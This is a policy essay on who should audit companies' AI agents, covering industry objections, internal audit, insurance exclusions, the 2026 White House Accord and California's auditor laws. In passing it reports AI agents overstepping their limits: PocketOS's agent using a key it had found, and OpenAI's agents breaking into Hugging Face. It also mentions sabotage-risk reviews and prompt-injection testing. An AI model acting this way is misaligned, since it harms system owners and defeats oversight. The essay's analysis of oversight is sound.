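BSA also worries about confidentiality. An auditor of the claims agent would need to see customers' letters about burglaries and house fires, and every extra copy could leak. Having the auditor work on the insurer's computers and take nothing away could reduce this risk.

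Cost is a harder problem. The US Chamber of Commerce has estimated the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". A $200,000 audit would cost 0.002% of annual revenue for a bank that earns $10 billion, but 10% for a software company that earns $2 million. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records a reply from the Certification Working Group that audits cost little compared with developing an AI system. This is more reassuring for developers than for deployers, because a company that buys a finished agent may have spent almost nothing on development.

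BSA's alternative is the impact assessment. The team behind an AI system writes down what the system is for, whom it could harm and what the company is doing about it, and other teams in the company decide whether the risks need more attention. BSA supports laws that require risk management programmes and impact assessments from companies that develop or deploy AI for high-risk uses, as long as the companies can do the work themselves. Regulators could ask for the assessments during an investigation, but by then somebody has usually been harmed. Self-assessment also has a poor record in US health care, as the HIPAA audits showed.

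In 2026 BSA opposed two Californian bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which the state has since enacted. BSA (2026) said on 14 August that the bills "put the cart before the horse". In a letter to the senator behind SB 813 on 25 August, it objected that California was about to designate expert auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an outside check or what an audit should examine. Choosing auditors this early could favour particular test methods before anyone knew whether they were the right ones.

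This objection has some merit. Singapore's voluntary test kit, for instance, did not check whether anyone could stop an agent. If a law had required companies to use that kit for their audits, they might have spent their budgets on it and neglected the checks it left out.

In its letter, BSA also complained that SB 813 set no minimum experience for auditors and did not require accreditation or independently validated methods, although a state designation would make customers and courts trust the auditors. It also objected that the bill made audits voluntary but treated them as relevant in lawsuits over harm from AI. BSA feared that companies would buy audits to defend themselves in court, and that outside audits would become expected in practice. It wanted the bill to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself prove negligence.

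BSA is right that a weak auditor with a state designation could do harm. But it is hard to set strict qualifications for a profession that barely exists, and few people will train for it if nobody has to hire them. BSA's argument about standards has also not kept up with the number published. In 2024 it said that ISO had published "a few" AI standards. In a 2026 letter it credited one committee of ISO and its sister body IEC with more than 20, but still called California's scheme premature and didn't say which missing standard would change its mind. BSA's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Salesforce, which would have to pay for many of the audits, and EY, which sells assurance.

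### What companies told the US government in 2024

NTIA's 2024 report is now mostly useful as history, because the companies and associations that sent comments were not thinking about AI agents that make payments or delete databases. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted the government to let industry assess itself. TechNet, a technology trade group, called mandatory independent audits premature.

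Most public advocates of self-governance are software vendors, but some of the objections to audits came from groups that represent deployers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose members are health insurers, considered third-party audits an immature way to detect or reduce bias. HRPA, commenting on AI in employment, argued that audits could be burdensome, deepen mistrust of the technology and violate intellectual property rights.

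Other commenters doubted that companies would choose strict audits without a law. One, Farley, wrote that market incentives probably favour lax audits, if they have any effect at all. Another, Protofect, saw few reasons for a company to commission an outside audit unless the law, a client or a partner required one.

NTIA accepted that standards were lacking and that audits could burden small businesses, but it thought the costs were manageable. Companies could share the cost of developing standards and build on the internal checks they already had to do. Auditors could ask specific questions instead of taking all the underlying data, which would also partly address BSA's concern about confidentiality.

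### One national rulebook

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national set of AI rules instead of a separate set in each state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. A hospital group with sites in ten states could have to document the same note-taking software in ten ways, and the extra paperwork would not make the software safer.

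CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also measures the benefit to the federal budget, so it is of little use for estimating what a deployer would save on compliance.

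CCIA has been losing politically. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law that the group had asked him to veto. In Congress, the original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as third-party audits. In November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would not override stricter state laws.

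Neither version would give deployers a single set of rules. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a bank or hospital that buys AI would still have to follow each state's rules for deployers. National rules also wouldn't settle who should do the checking, since Congress could require outside audits nationwide or not require them at all.

### Internal audit

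If no outsider has to check the insurer, someone inside it must notice that an engineer has raised the agent's payment limit to £5,000. In a large company this is a job for internal audit, a department that tests the company's controls and reports directly to the board. If the auditors reported to the head of claims instead, she could delay an awkward finding or leave the agent out of next year's audit plan, because she wants the agent to clear a backlog.

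*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers could set up such a department. The paper is partly meant to help developers follow an EU code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models. Most of the design choices also apply to deployers, with some changes.

| Design choice | At a frontier developer | At a deployer such as the home insurer |
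|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model, the systems around it, and governance | Mainly systems and governance, plus tests of how the agent behaves |
| Who does the work | Employees, outside specialists or both | The same choice, with specialists for tests such as prompt injection |
| How often | Yearly for stable areas, more often where risks change quickly | Yearly, plus a review when the model, tools or payment limit change |
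| What auditors may see | Nearly everything, with special protection for the model's weights | Everything the deployer holds, plus whatever the vendor's contract allows |

System audits are more useful to a deployer than model audits, because a deployer can't examine how the developer trained the model. System audits test whether logs, access controls and incident plans work in live operation, and Gomez and colleagues expect ordinary IT and security audit skills to transfer well. Governance audits are cheaper, but they can miss technical failures. In 2017, attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that Equifax, a credit reporting company, had left unpatched even though it had risk registers and incident policies.

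Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. A company can also change the arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Outside specialists sometimes see little more than the company shows them. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. A deployer has less reason to restrict its auditors this way, because it usually has no model weights to protect.

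High-risk areas usually get an internal audit once a year, and moderate-risk ones every one to two years. This is too slow for an agent whose vendor might replace the model next week. An ad hoc review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance, but the insurer could order one before each increase in the payment limit. The insurer could also use software to compare the agent's actual payment limit with the approved one every night. Gomez and colleagues call this continuous auditing, and point out that someone must oversee the auditing software.

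The obvious weakness is that the company is auditing itself. Even if internal auditors are honest and well protected, their reports usually stay private, so policyholders can't use them to choose an insurer. The board can also accept a risk that mostly falls on customers. Small companies may not be able to audit themselves properly. In a ten-person software company, the person who checks the agent's permissions may well be the person who set them.

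### Checks by customers

Customers can check what a company's own auditors have not. A hospital that buys note-taking software can send the vendor a questionnaire, write security duties into the contract, and reserve the right to audit the vendor. BSA notes that customers already ask software companies for SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certificates, although the law generally does not require these audits. Large buyers can evidently create demand for audits on their own.

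Questionnaires are cheap, but the vendor writes the answers. If the hospital asks whether the vendor tests for prompt injection, "yes" might mean that an engineer tried ten prompts one afternoon. It would be better to ask when the vendor last ran the test, on which version, how many attempts it made and how many succeeded. The hospital can then ask for the test report.

A contract can help hold the vendor to those answers by letting the hospital leave or claim compensation if the vendor changes the model without notice or hides an incident. But a hospital chain can negotiate these terms more easily than a small clinic, which may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Compensation under the contract goes to the hospital or clinic, so a patient harmed by a wrong note has to make a separate claim.

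The right to audit is the most powerful of these tools, but few customers can use it. If a vendor has 400 customers and each spends two days a year auditing it, the vendor must host 800 audit days a year, or more than three audits on every working day. Vendors therefore prefer to give all their customers the same SOC 2 report or certificate. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but customers then rely on an outside audit whose scope the vendor chose.

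These checks also mostly protect business customers from their suppliers. A policyholder with a £200 claim cannot send the insurer a questionnaire about its AI agent. She can switch insurers after a wrongly refused claim, but most people compare prices when they buy a policy and find out how the insurer treats claims later. An insurer that refuses valid claims may even be able to charge less and attract more customers.

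### Insurance

An insurer that covers a deployer's losses has a financial reason to examine the deployer's controls. Before selling a policy to a company whose AI agent pays suppliers, the insurer could ask which payments the agent can make without approval, whether it can add a new bank account, who can stop it and when the company last tested it. The insurer can then charge a higher premium, require a control or refuse cover.

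Insurance without these checks can make a company less careful. Suppose a control costs £60,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a £5 million loss by two percentage points. It prevents an expected loss of £100,000 a year, so an uninsured company should buy it. If the company has insurance and pays only the first £100,000 of any loss, the control saves it just £2,000 a year. It will probably skip the control unless the insurer makes it a condition of cover or lowers the premium by at least £58,000. To do either, the insurer needs to know whether the control is in place.

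Many insurers are now trying to avoid the risk altogether. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, published three exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Their definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, according to a lawyer cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

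Some insurers have gone further. In 2025, Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion in policies that cover directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. The exclusion applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. National Law Review points out, however, that a definition of AI wide enough to include predictive text may be ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguity against the insurer.

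Exclusions can encourage care, because the deployer has to pay for its own mistakes, but only if it knows that it has lost its cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, says that most companies don't know (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). An insurer that excludes AI also has little reason to ask about a company's agents.

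Insurance exclusions could discourage good internal rules. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that some insurance policies will exclude losses from breaches of a company's AI governance policy. A company with strict rules could then lose cover when an employee broke them, while a company with vague rules might keep it. Lawyers would have a reason to recommend vague rules, which are much harder to audit against.

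Other insurers are starting to sell cover specifically for AI. From 1 January 2027, Cowbell plans to offer a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy will cover cases where an agent exceeds its authority, acts without required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate output. To show that an agent exceeded its authority, a customer will probably need a written limit on that authority and a log of what the agent did. The policy might therefore improve customers' record-keeping even if the insurer never visits them.

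Insurers often simulate how likely an AI system is to make errors before they price a policy. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls this a de facto audit. AIUC also combines insurance with AIUC-1 certification. But cover is still limited. Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, which might be enough for a small company but not for a large bank. According to a lawyer quoted by Carrier Management (2026), customers can resist policy exclusions at renewal, which may partly determine how far the exclusions spread. A large bank can resist them more easily than a furniture shop can.

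Cyber insurance, which is older than AI insurance, offers some evidence about whether insurers improve security. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, published in 2021 by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped. *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (Woods and Moore, 2020) also described market pressures that limit insurers' influence. An insurer that asks difficult questions may lose the customer to a competitor that asks fewer. After heavy losses from ransomware, however, many insurers began to require controls such as multifactor authentication.

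If AI insurance follows the same path, strict underwriting will come only after many expensive failures. Underwriters will also need to ask new questions. Kenneally says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company gains if underwriters distrust their existing forms, so the exact figure deserves caution, but her general point is sound. Multifactor authentication, for example, would not have stopped PocketOS's agent from using a key it had found.

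### Controls by model suppliers

Developers can also police the companies that use their models. Their usage policies forbid activities such as fraud and writing malware. Developers can scan requests for signs of these activities, verify customers' identities before allowing access to dangerous capabilities, and suspend accounts that break the rules. They can do this in minutes without a court order, and they can spot the same attack across thousands of customers.

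Anthropic used this power when it limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks. Fortune (2026) reports that it added another 150 organisations in June 2026. Restricted access can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it is not an audit of the organisations that get in, and a trustworthy bank can still give an AI agent a key that never expires.

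A developer sees the requests that reach its model but usually not the systems the model is connected to. To recognise the danger at PocketOS, Anthropic would have needed to know what the Railway token allowed and where the backups were. Some customers also negotiate contracts that bar the developer from keeping any of their data, which protects privacy but leaves less to check later.

Vendors make supervision harder still. If the vendor sends the home insurer's requests through the same account as those of 200 other companies, the developer may not know which company is responsible for a suspicious request. Suspending the account would stop all 201 companies' agents, including some that may be doing urgent work.

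The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the customers it checks. It loses little by suspending a start-up that pays $2,000 a year, but it will probably call a bank that pays $20 million and give it several chances to fix the problem. A thorough investigation might also show that the developer's own model was partly to blame. Supplier controls are therefore most convincing against outright abuse, where the developer's reputation is at risk and the customer is easy to give up. They are much weaker against a large, respectable customer that runs its agents carelessly.

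### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight for frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they access technical systems in unintended ways.
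- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord does not name a common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. Mondaq reports that California enacted its laws on AI auditors in the same month.

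The signatories have since set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they promised on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each aims for its board committee to meet by then to review compliance. These deadlines help outsiders notice a broken promise, but the Accord sets no penalty for one.

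Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. The law firm also warns that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Competition law limits how far competitors can cooperate to govern their own industry.

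The Accord also complicates the argument that firms know their own systems best. These six companies have far more AI expertise than almost any bank or hospital, yet they agreed to let an outsider check their controls. Their agreement is consistent with the position of BSA, which accepts voluntary audits and includes OpenAI as a member. But it suggests that inside knowledge is not enough to earn the public's trust.

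The Accord refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", but all six signatories are technology companies, with no bank, hospital or retailer among them. Crowell & Moring says it remains to be seen whether deployers will adopt it. They could copy its structure fairly easily, since many large companies already have internal auditors and a board committee that receives their reports. For now, none of the four layers includes a check on how the signatories' customers run the models.

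## The case for private auditors licensed by government

Each signatory of the White House Accord will hire an outside auditor, but nobody else has to approve the auditor or review its work. Bank examiners answer to the public, but few companies have an examiner. Supporters of licensed private auditors want to solve both problems by having private firms supply the specialists and carry out the audits, while the government decides who may audit, sets the rules, and takes away the licences of firms that audit badly.

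Britain's annual MOT test for cars works this way. Private garages test the cars, while a government agency authorises the garages, decides what a car needs to pass, and can withdraw a garage's authorisation. The government could not easily test every car itself, and few people would trust owners to test their own. AI auditing is harder, though, because it lacks tests as widely accepted as those mechanics use for brakes.

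If a licensed auditor approved the home insurer's claims agent without noticing that the payment limit was £5,000 instead of £500, the state could bar the auditor from auditing anyone. The auditor would therefore risk losing all its audit clients, not just the insurer.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI regulation, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed a version of this idea, which they called a regulatory market, in papers from 2019 and 2023. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of harmful errors, and licenses private regulators, which design their own methods for achieving those results. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government monitors the results and can revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fail to achieve them.

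Under this scheme, the home insurer might choose between a regulator that sends thousands of test claims to the agent overnight and one that employs experienced claims handlers. Whichever met the government's target at a lower cost would attract more clients. The scheme also addresses the problem of outdated public rules. A private regulator could change its test for prompt injection within a week of learning about a new attack, and the government would have to change the target only if it wanted a different result.

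Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this, so the government must be able to tell good regulators from bad ones. Suppose each client of a careful regulator has a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year, and each client of a careless one has a 2% chance. If both have 50 clients, the careful regulator has about a 61% chance of a year without incidents (0.99⁵⁰), and the careless one has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰). One year without incidents is therefore weak evidence of a regulator's quality.

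The government can compare private regulators more easily on frequent errors than on rare disasters. An insurer that decides 50,000 claims a year makes enough wrong decisions for a quick comparison, provided that someone independent checks a sample. For rare disasters, the government would have to examine how the regulators work, perhaps by repeating some of their audits. It would therefore need some technical staff, although far fewer than if it audited every company itself.

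### Audits designed for developers

Brundage and colleagues published their plan for auditing frontier developers in January 2026. They want private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, so that the public doesn't have to trust companies to check themselves or rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed. An auditor that works with several companies can also find a problem at one and then look for it at the others.

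Some of the paper's co-authors have a stake in the plan, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and of AIUC, which sells certificates and insurance. According to the paper, being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

The plan regulates auditors more strictly than most existing certificates do. It calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit and use standard contract terms, so that a company could not shop around for an easy audit. There would be a waiting period before anyone could move from an AI company to an auditor, or the reverse.

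Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the whole company.

Several parts of the plan would need to change before it suited deployers:

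- **Reuse of earlier audits:** A bank's auditor would need to start from an audit of the model and another of the vendor's agent, then concentrate on the bank's own data, permissions and staff.
- **Confidentiality:** Developers mainly need to protect their models and research, while deployers need to protect their customers' data.
- **Frequency:** There are only a few frontier developers but a huge number of deployers. Most deployers could not have a deep audit every year, so the law would need to say which agents justify one.
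- **Types of harm:** An auditor of the claims agent would spend little time on biological weapons and a lot on forged invoices and wrongly refused claims.

The assurance levels would adapt well. At the lowest level, the insurer's auditor might read documents and test a copy of the agent that the insurer had prepared. At the next level, the auditor would export the permissions and logs directly from the insurer's systems. At a still higher level, the auditor would arrive unannounced and compare the agent's payment log with records from the insurer's bank.

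High assurance may even be easier to reach at a deployer than at a developer, because payments are recorded outside the company and a training run may not be. An insurer that deploys AI, for example, would find it hard to hide a payment that also appears in its bank's records. An auditor still couldn't rule out every deception, such as an unregistered agent on a separate network.

Under the plan, audit findings would also state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions changed, an idea that suits deployers well. The insurer's report might hold only while the agent used the same model version and the payment limit stayed at £500. If the insurer's nightly check found a higher limit, anyone relying on the audit would know it had expired.

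### California's two laws on AI auditors

California is the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register with the state. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors that the state has designated as experts in assessing AI risks.

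| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | IVO (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the status | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit in California, from 1 January 2029 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| What the auditor submits | The laws it audits against, its services, any relevant certifications, and a written procedure based on recognised standards | Its qualifications, test methods and metrics, and evidence that it meets the state's criteria |
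| Main independence rules | No interest likely to impair its objectivity, no review of its own earlier work, and a 12-month gap for staff who were responsible for the subject of the audit at the client | No operational or management dependence on the client, and no fee that depends on the result |
| What happens to a bad auditor | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general or another authority | Suspension or loss of the designation |

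Registration alone does not prove much skill. As Mondaq describes the process, an auditor must list its certifications but does not appear to have to pass an exam. The conduct rules are more demanding. An auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years and tell the state within 90 days about any important change to its published details. Accountants in good standing with the California Board of Accountancy automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules. This makes sense for independence, since accountants already follow strict rules on it, but good standing does not show that they can test an AI agent.

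AB 1405 also sets out what an audit report must contain, including the audit's scope, results, and limitations, steps to fix any deficiencies, and a signed statement on compliance. This would help with the four misleading badges on the vendor's website, but only if buyers saw the full report and not just a logo. They could then find out that the audit covered a different agent.

The definition of a covered audit leaves a large gap. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines it as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. If a retailer hired a specialist to attack its refund agent and no state law required protection against those attacks, the specialist might not need to register. A company's own audit staff probably wouldn't need to register either, because the definition of an AI auditor covers those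 who audit on behalf of someone else.

#### Payment and independence

SB 813 allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the outcome. The IVO must reach its conclusions free from the company's control, and the state must consider how the IVO manages conflicts of interest.

These terms prevent an obvious bribe, such as a £50,000 bonus for a clean report, but the company can still hire a different IVO next year. The text also sets no limit on how much of an IVO's income can come from one client. An IVO that earned 70% of its income from a single bank would have a strong reason to keep that bank happy, even on a fixed fee. The state could address this in its detailed criteria, since the law requires the state to consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement.

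#### What an audit is worth in court

Under section 8898.4, no developer, deployer or operator has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit as a condition of doing business in California. But the section gives them an incentive to do so, because an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

Mondaq suggests that courts may count such an audit in the company's favour, but the text doesn't specify which side should benefit. Suppose an auditor warned a retailer that its agent could refund $5,000 instead of $500, and the retailer did nothing. A lawyer for someone who lost money could use the report against the retailer. Some companies might therefore avoid audits, or ask for a scope so narrow that the auditor is unlikely to find anything embarrassing.

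The enacted law gives companies without an audit only part of the protection that BSA wanted for them. It creates no liability solely for failing to comply with a standard, but it doesn't specify how courts should treat a company that never hired an auditor.

#### How the bill changed

An earlier version would have given the state a larger role. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June text, describes a seven-member commission that would have published minimum and advanced standards. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced standards would have applied to AI systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would have been the auditors qualified to assess those systems. The organisation Fathom sponsored the bill, and several technology trade associations opposed it.

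The final law drops the commission and both kinds of standard. Instead, the Government Operations Agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups to help identify suitable ones, so California will designate expert auditors without first writing its own description of a safe AI system. This supports BSA's complaint that the state is choosing auditors too early, although its members are unlikely to have preferred a commission with the power to write standards.

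Deployers have a weaker position than developers in this process. The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency can also consult companies that deploy AI, but the law doesn't guarantee a hospital or bank a seat on the groups. However, the criteria for IVOs refer to AI systems "in operation", so an IVO could in principle assess a hospital's note-taking software as well as a developer's model.

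### The executive order and the November recommendations

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The bill gives the agency until the start of 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, moves that deadline to 1 May 2027 and gives the agency until 1 December 2027 to set up the registry of auditors and start using it. Mondaq's summary gives both May and December dates for the registry, but the text of the order supports December.

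The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger laws for frontier developers. The agency was to consider having IVOs work permanently inside developers' labs, verify their safety reports, and check that each developer could shut down its models.

The Governor of California announced the recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would make the state responsible for baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised the agency.

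Several recommendations would move California's voluntary scheme closer to her regulatory market. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that evaluators would have full access to the people and information they needed, and that the state would see their unredacted findings. Wiblin, a podcast host, is campaigning for the plan, though he wants parts of it to go further and warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every lab in depth.

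The recommendations may depart from Hadfield and Clark's scheme, in which each company picks its private regulator. CalMatters reports that the group wants California to consider having officials assign auditors to companies instead. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs because they want more work from them. Assignment would remove much of this pressure, but good auditors could no longer win clients by being better than their competitors, so officials would have to judge auditors' quality themselves.

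None of this is law, but legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Wiblin reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has welcomed the proposals on standards, independent verification, incident reports and shutdowns.

The proposals would do little for most customers of deployers, because they address only catastrophic risk. State law defines this as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. It would take well over a million wrong payments of £500 to reach $1 billion. Some of the people who made the proposals argue that training auditors on catastrophic risks will make it easier to check for other harms later. This is plausible for prompt injection, which requires many of the same skills, but less so for wrongly refused insurance claims.

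### Who already has to be audited

Most laws that require outside AI audits concern developers. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill, also concerns large developers. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House, would combine third-party audits with a three-year block on state laws about AI development. A Chicago bank that bought an audited model would know more about the model, but the audit would not cover the bank itself.

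California's SB 1119 is an exception because it covers chatbot operators. These include some deployers, since a company can operate a chatbot without having trained the model behind it. A coding agent like PocketOS's, which doesn't interact with the public, is a different kind of product.

The broadest audit duty for deployers comes from a privacy rule that isn't specifically about AI. Regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency, in force since January 2026, require a yearly cybersecurity audit from two groups of businesses. One group earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The other has annual revenue above about $26.6 million and handles the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive personal information of at least 50,000 consumers. The first reports are due on these dates:

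| Annual revenue | First audit report due |
|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 1 April 2029 |
| Under $50 million | 1 April 2030 |

A large retailer with a customer-service agent would probably qualify. Its auditor would look at access rights, logs, suppliers and incident plans where they are relevant to protecting personal information, so the audit should cover the agent's access to customer records. But the rules don't mention prompt injection, and they wouldn't cover an agent that refused valid refunds without leaking any data. Much of the customer data at banks and hospitals is also exempt, because federal privacy laws already cover it.

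California requires many deployers to have an audit, but the auditor can be an employee who is independent of the security programme. The most senior internal auditor must report to an executive who isn't directly responsible for that programme. No finding may rest mainly on management's assertions, a concern that Brundage and colleagues also address with their assurance levels. The business sends the agency only a certification that it completed the audit, so the agency won't routinely see what the auditor found. For AI, California has started to regulate outside auditors, but it doesn't require anyone to use them.

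### Matching the auditor to the risk

The US Defense Department has built a more complete system for its contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It has three levels, based mainly on how sensitive the information on a contractor's systems is.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that isn't meant for the public | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year |
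| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as some technical drawings | 110 requirements from NIST | The contractor or an accredited private assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that faces the most capable attackers | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years, after a private assessment at level 2 |

At every level, a senior official of the contractor must also confirm each year that the company still complies. A false statement can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover several times its losses. Even a self-assessment is therefore riskier to sign than a vendor's questionnaire.

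Private assessors must be authorised by an accreditation body that the department approves, and must have the security of their own systems checked by government assessors. They can't advise a contractor on its preparations and then assess the result. AIUC helps companies close gaps and then tests their agents, which would probably conflict with that rule.

Contractors that fall short at level 2 receive a conditional status and have 180 days to fix the gaps, provided they score at least 80% of the maximum and none of the gaps is on a list of essential requirements. A similar rule for the claims agent might give the insurer time to correct a missing entry in its register but require it to stop the agent immediately if the agent could pay any account.

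The department is introducing the programme in stages. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 was scheduled to start on 10 November 2026, when private assessments at level 2 would become a regular condition of new contracts. Level 3 would follow a year later, and the programme would be in full use in 2028. The department expected about 77,000 of some 221,000 companies to need a private assessment, but fewer than 100 firms were authorised to do them in autumn 2025.

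Only about 1,500 companies, less than 1% of the total, were expected to need government assessors. One visit to each every three years would mean around 500 visits a year. The best practical argument for licensed private auditors is that they let the government send its own experts to the companies where a failure would be worst, while private auditors check the rest more thoroughly than a questionnaire would.

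For AI agents, though, factors like the OCC's would be a better way to choose the level than the sensitivity of data. A chatbot that answers questions from a public website might need only a self-assessment. A licensed auditor could assess the home insurer's agent, and government examiners could assess an agent that controls large payments between banks.

CMMC also took years to introduce. The department announced it in 2019, simplified it in 2021 and only began to put it into contracts in late 2025. The underlying security requirements were already written when it started, whereas an AI scheme would begin with less agreement about what to test.

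### Fragmentation, cost and false comfort

A company that operates in many states could face a different set of licensed auditors in each. California's registry will list the state laws that each auditor checks, and Illinois has its own audit rule for frontier models. To limit duplication, SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept earlier work that meets substantially similar requirements. Acceptance is not automatic, according to Mondaq, so a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would still need someone to compare the certificate's requirements with the agency's criteria and test whatever was missing.

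States could go further by recognising each other's auditors while keeping their own rules. One firm could then visit a hospital group once and check its note-taking software against ten sets of requirements. The proposed three-year federal block would help the group less, because it targets laws on AI development and the group's duties come mostly from laws on AI use.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models. Few independent auditors could have paid for this, so OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the credits for free. It also provided the model METR used, which was from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

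A normal audit of a deployer should need much less computing. If the claims agent handles 50,000 claims a year and each produces 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) of logs, an AI model priced at $5 per million tokens could read the whole year's logs for $2,500. Most of the bill would be for people who understand insurance and security. As a rough guide to how costs differ between levels, the Defense Department estimated that under CMMC a small company would pay about $6,000 for a level 1 self-assessment and $105,000 for a private assessment at level 2, not counting the safeguards themselves.

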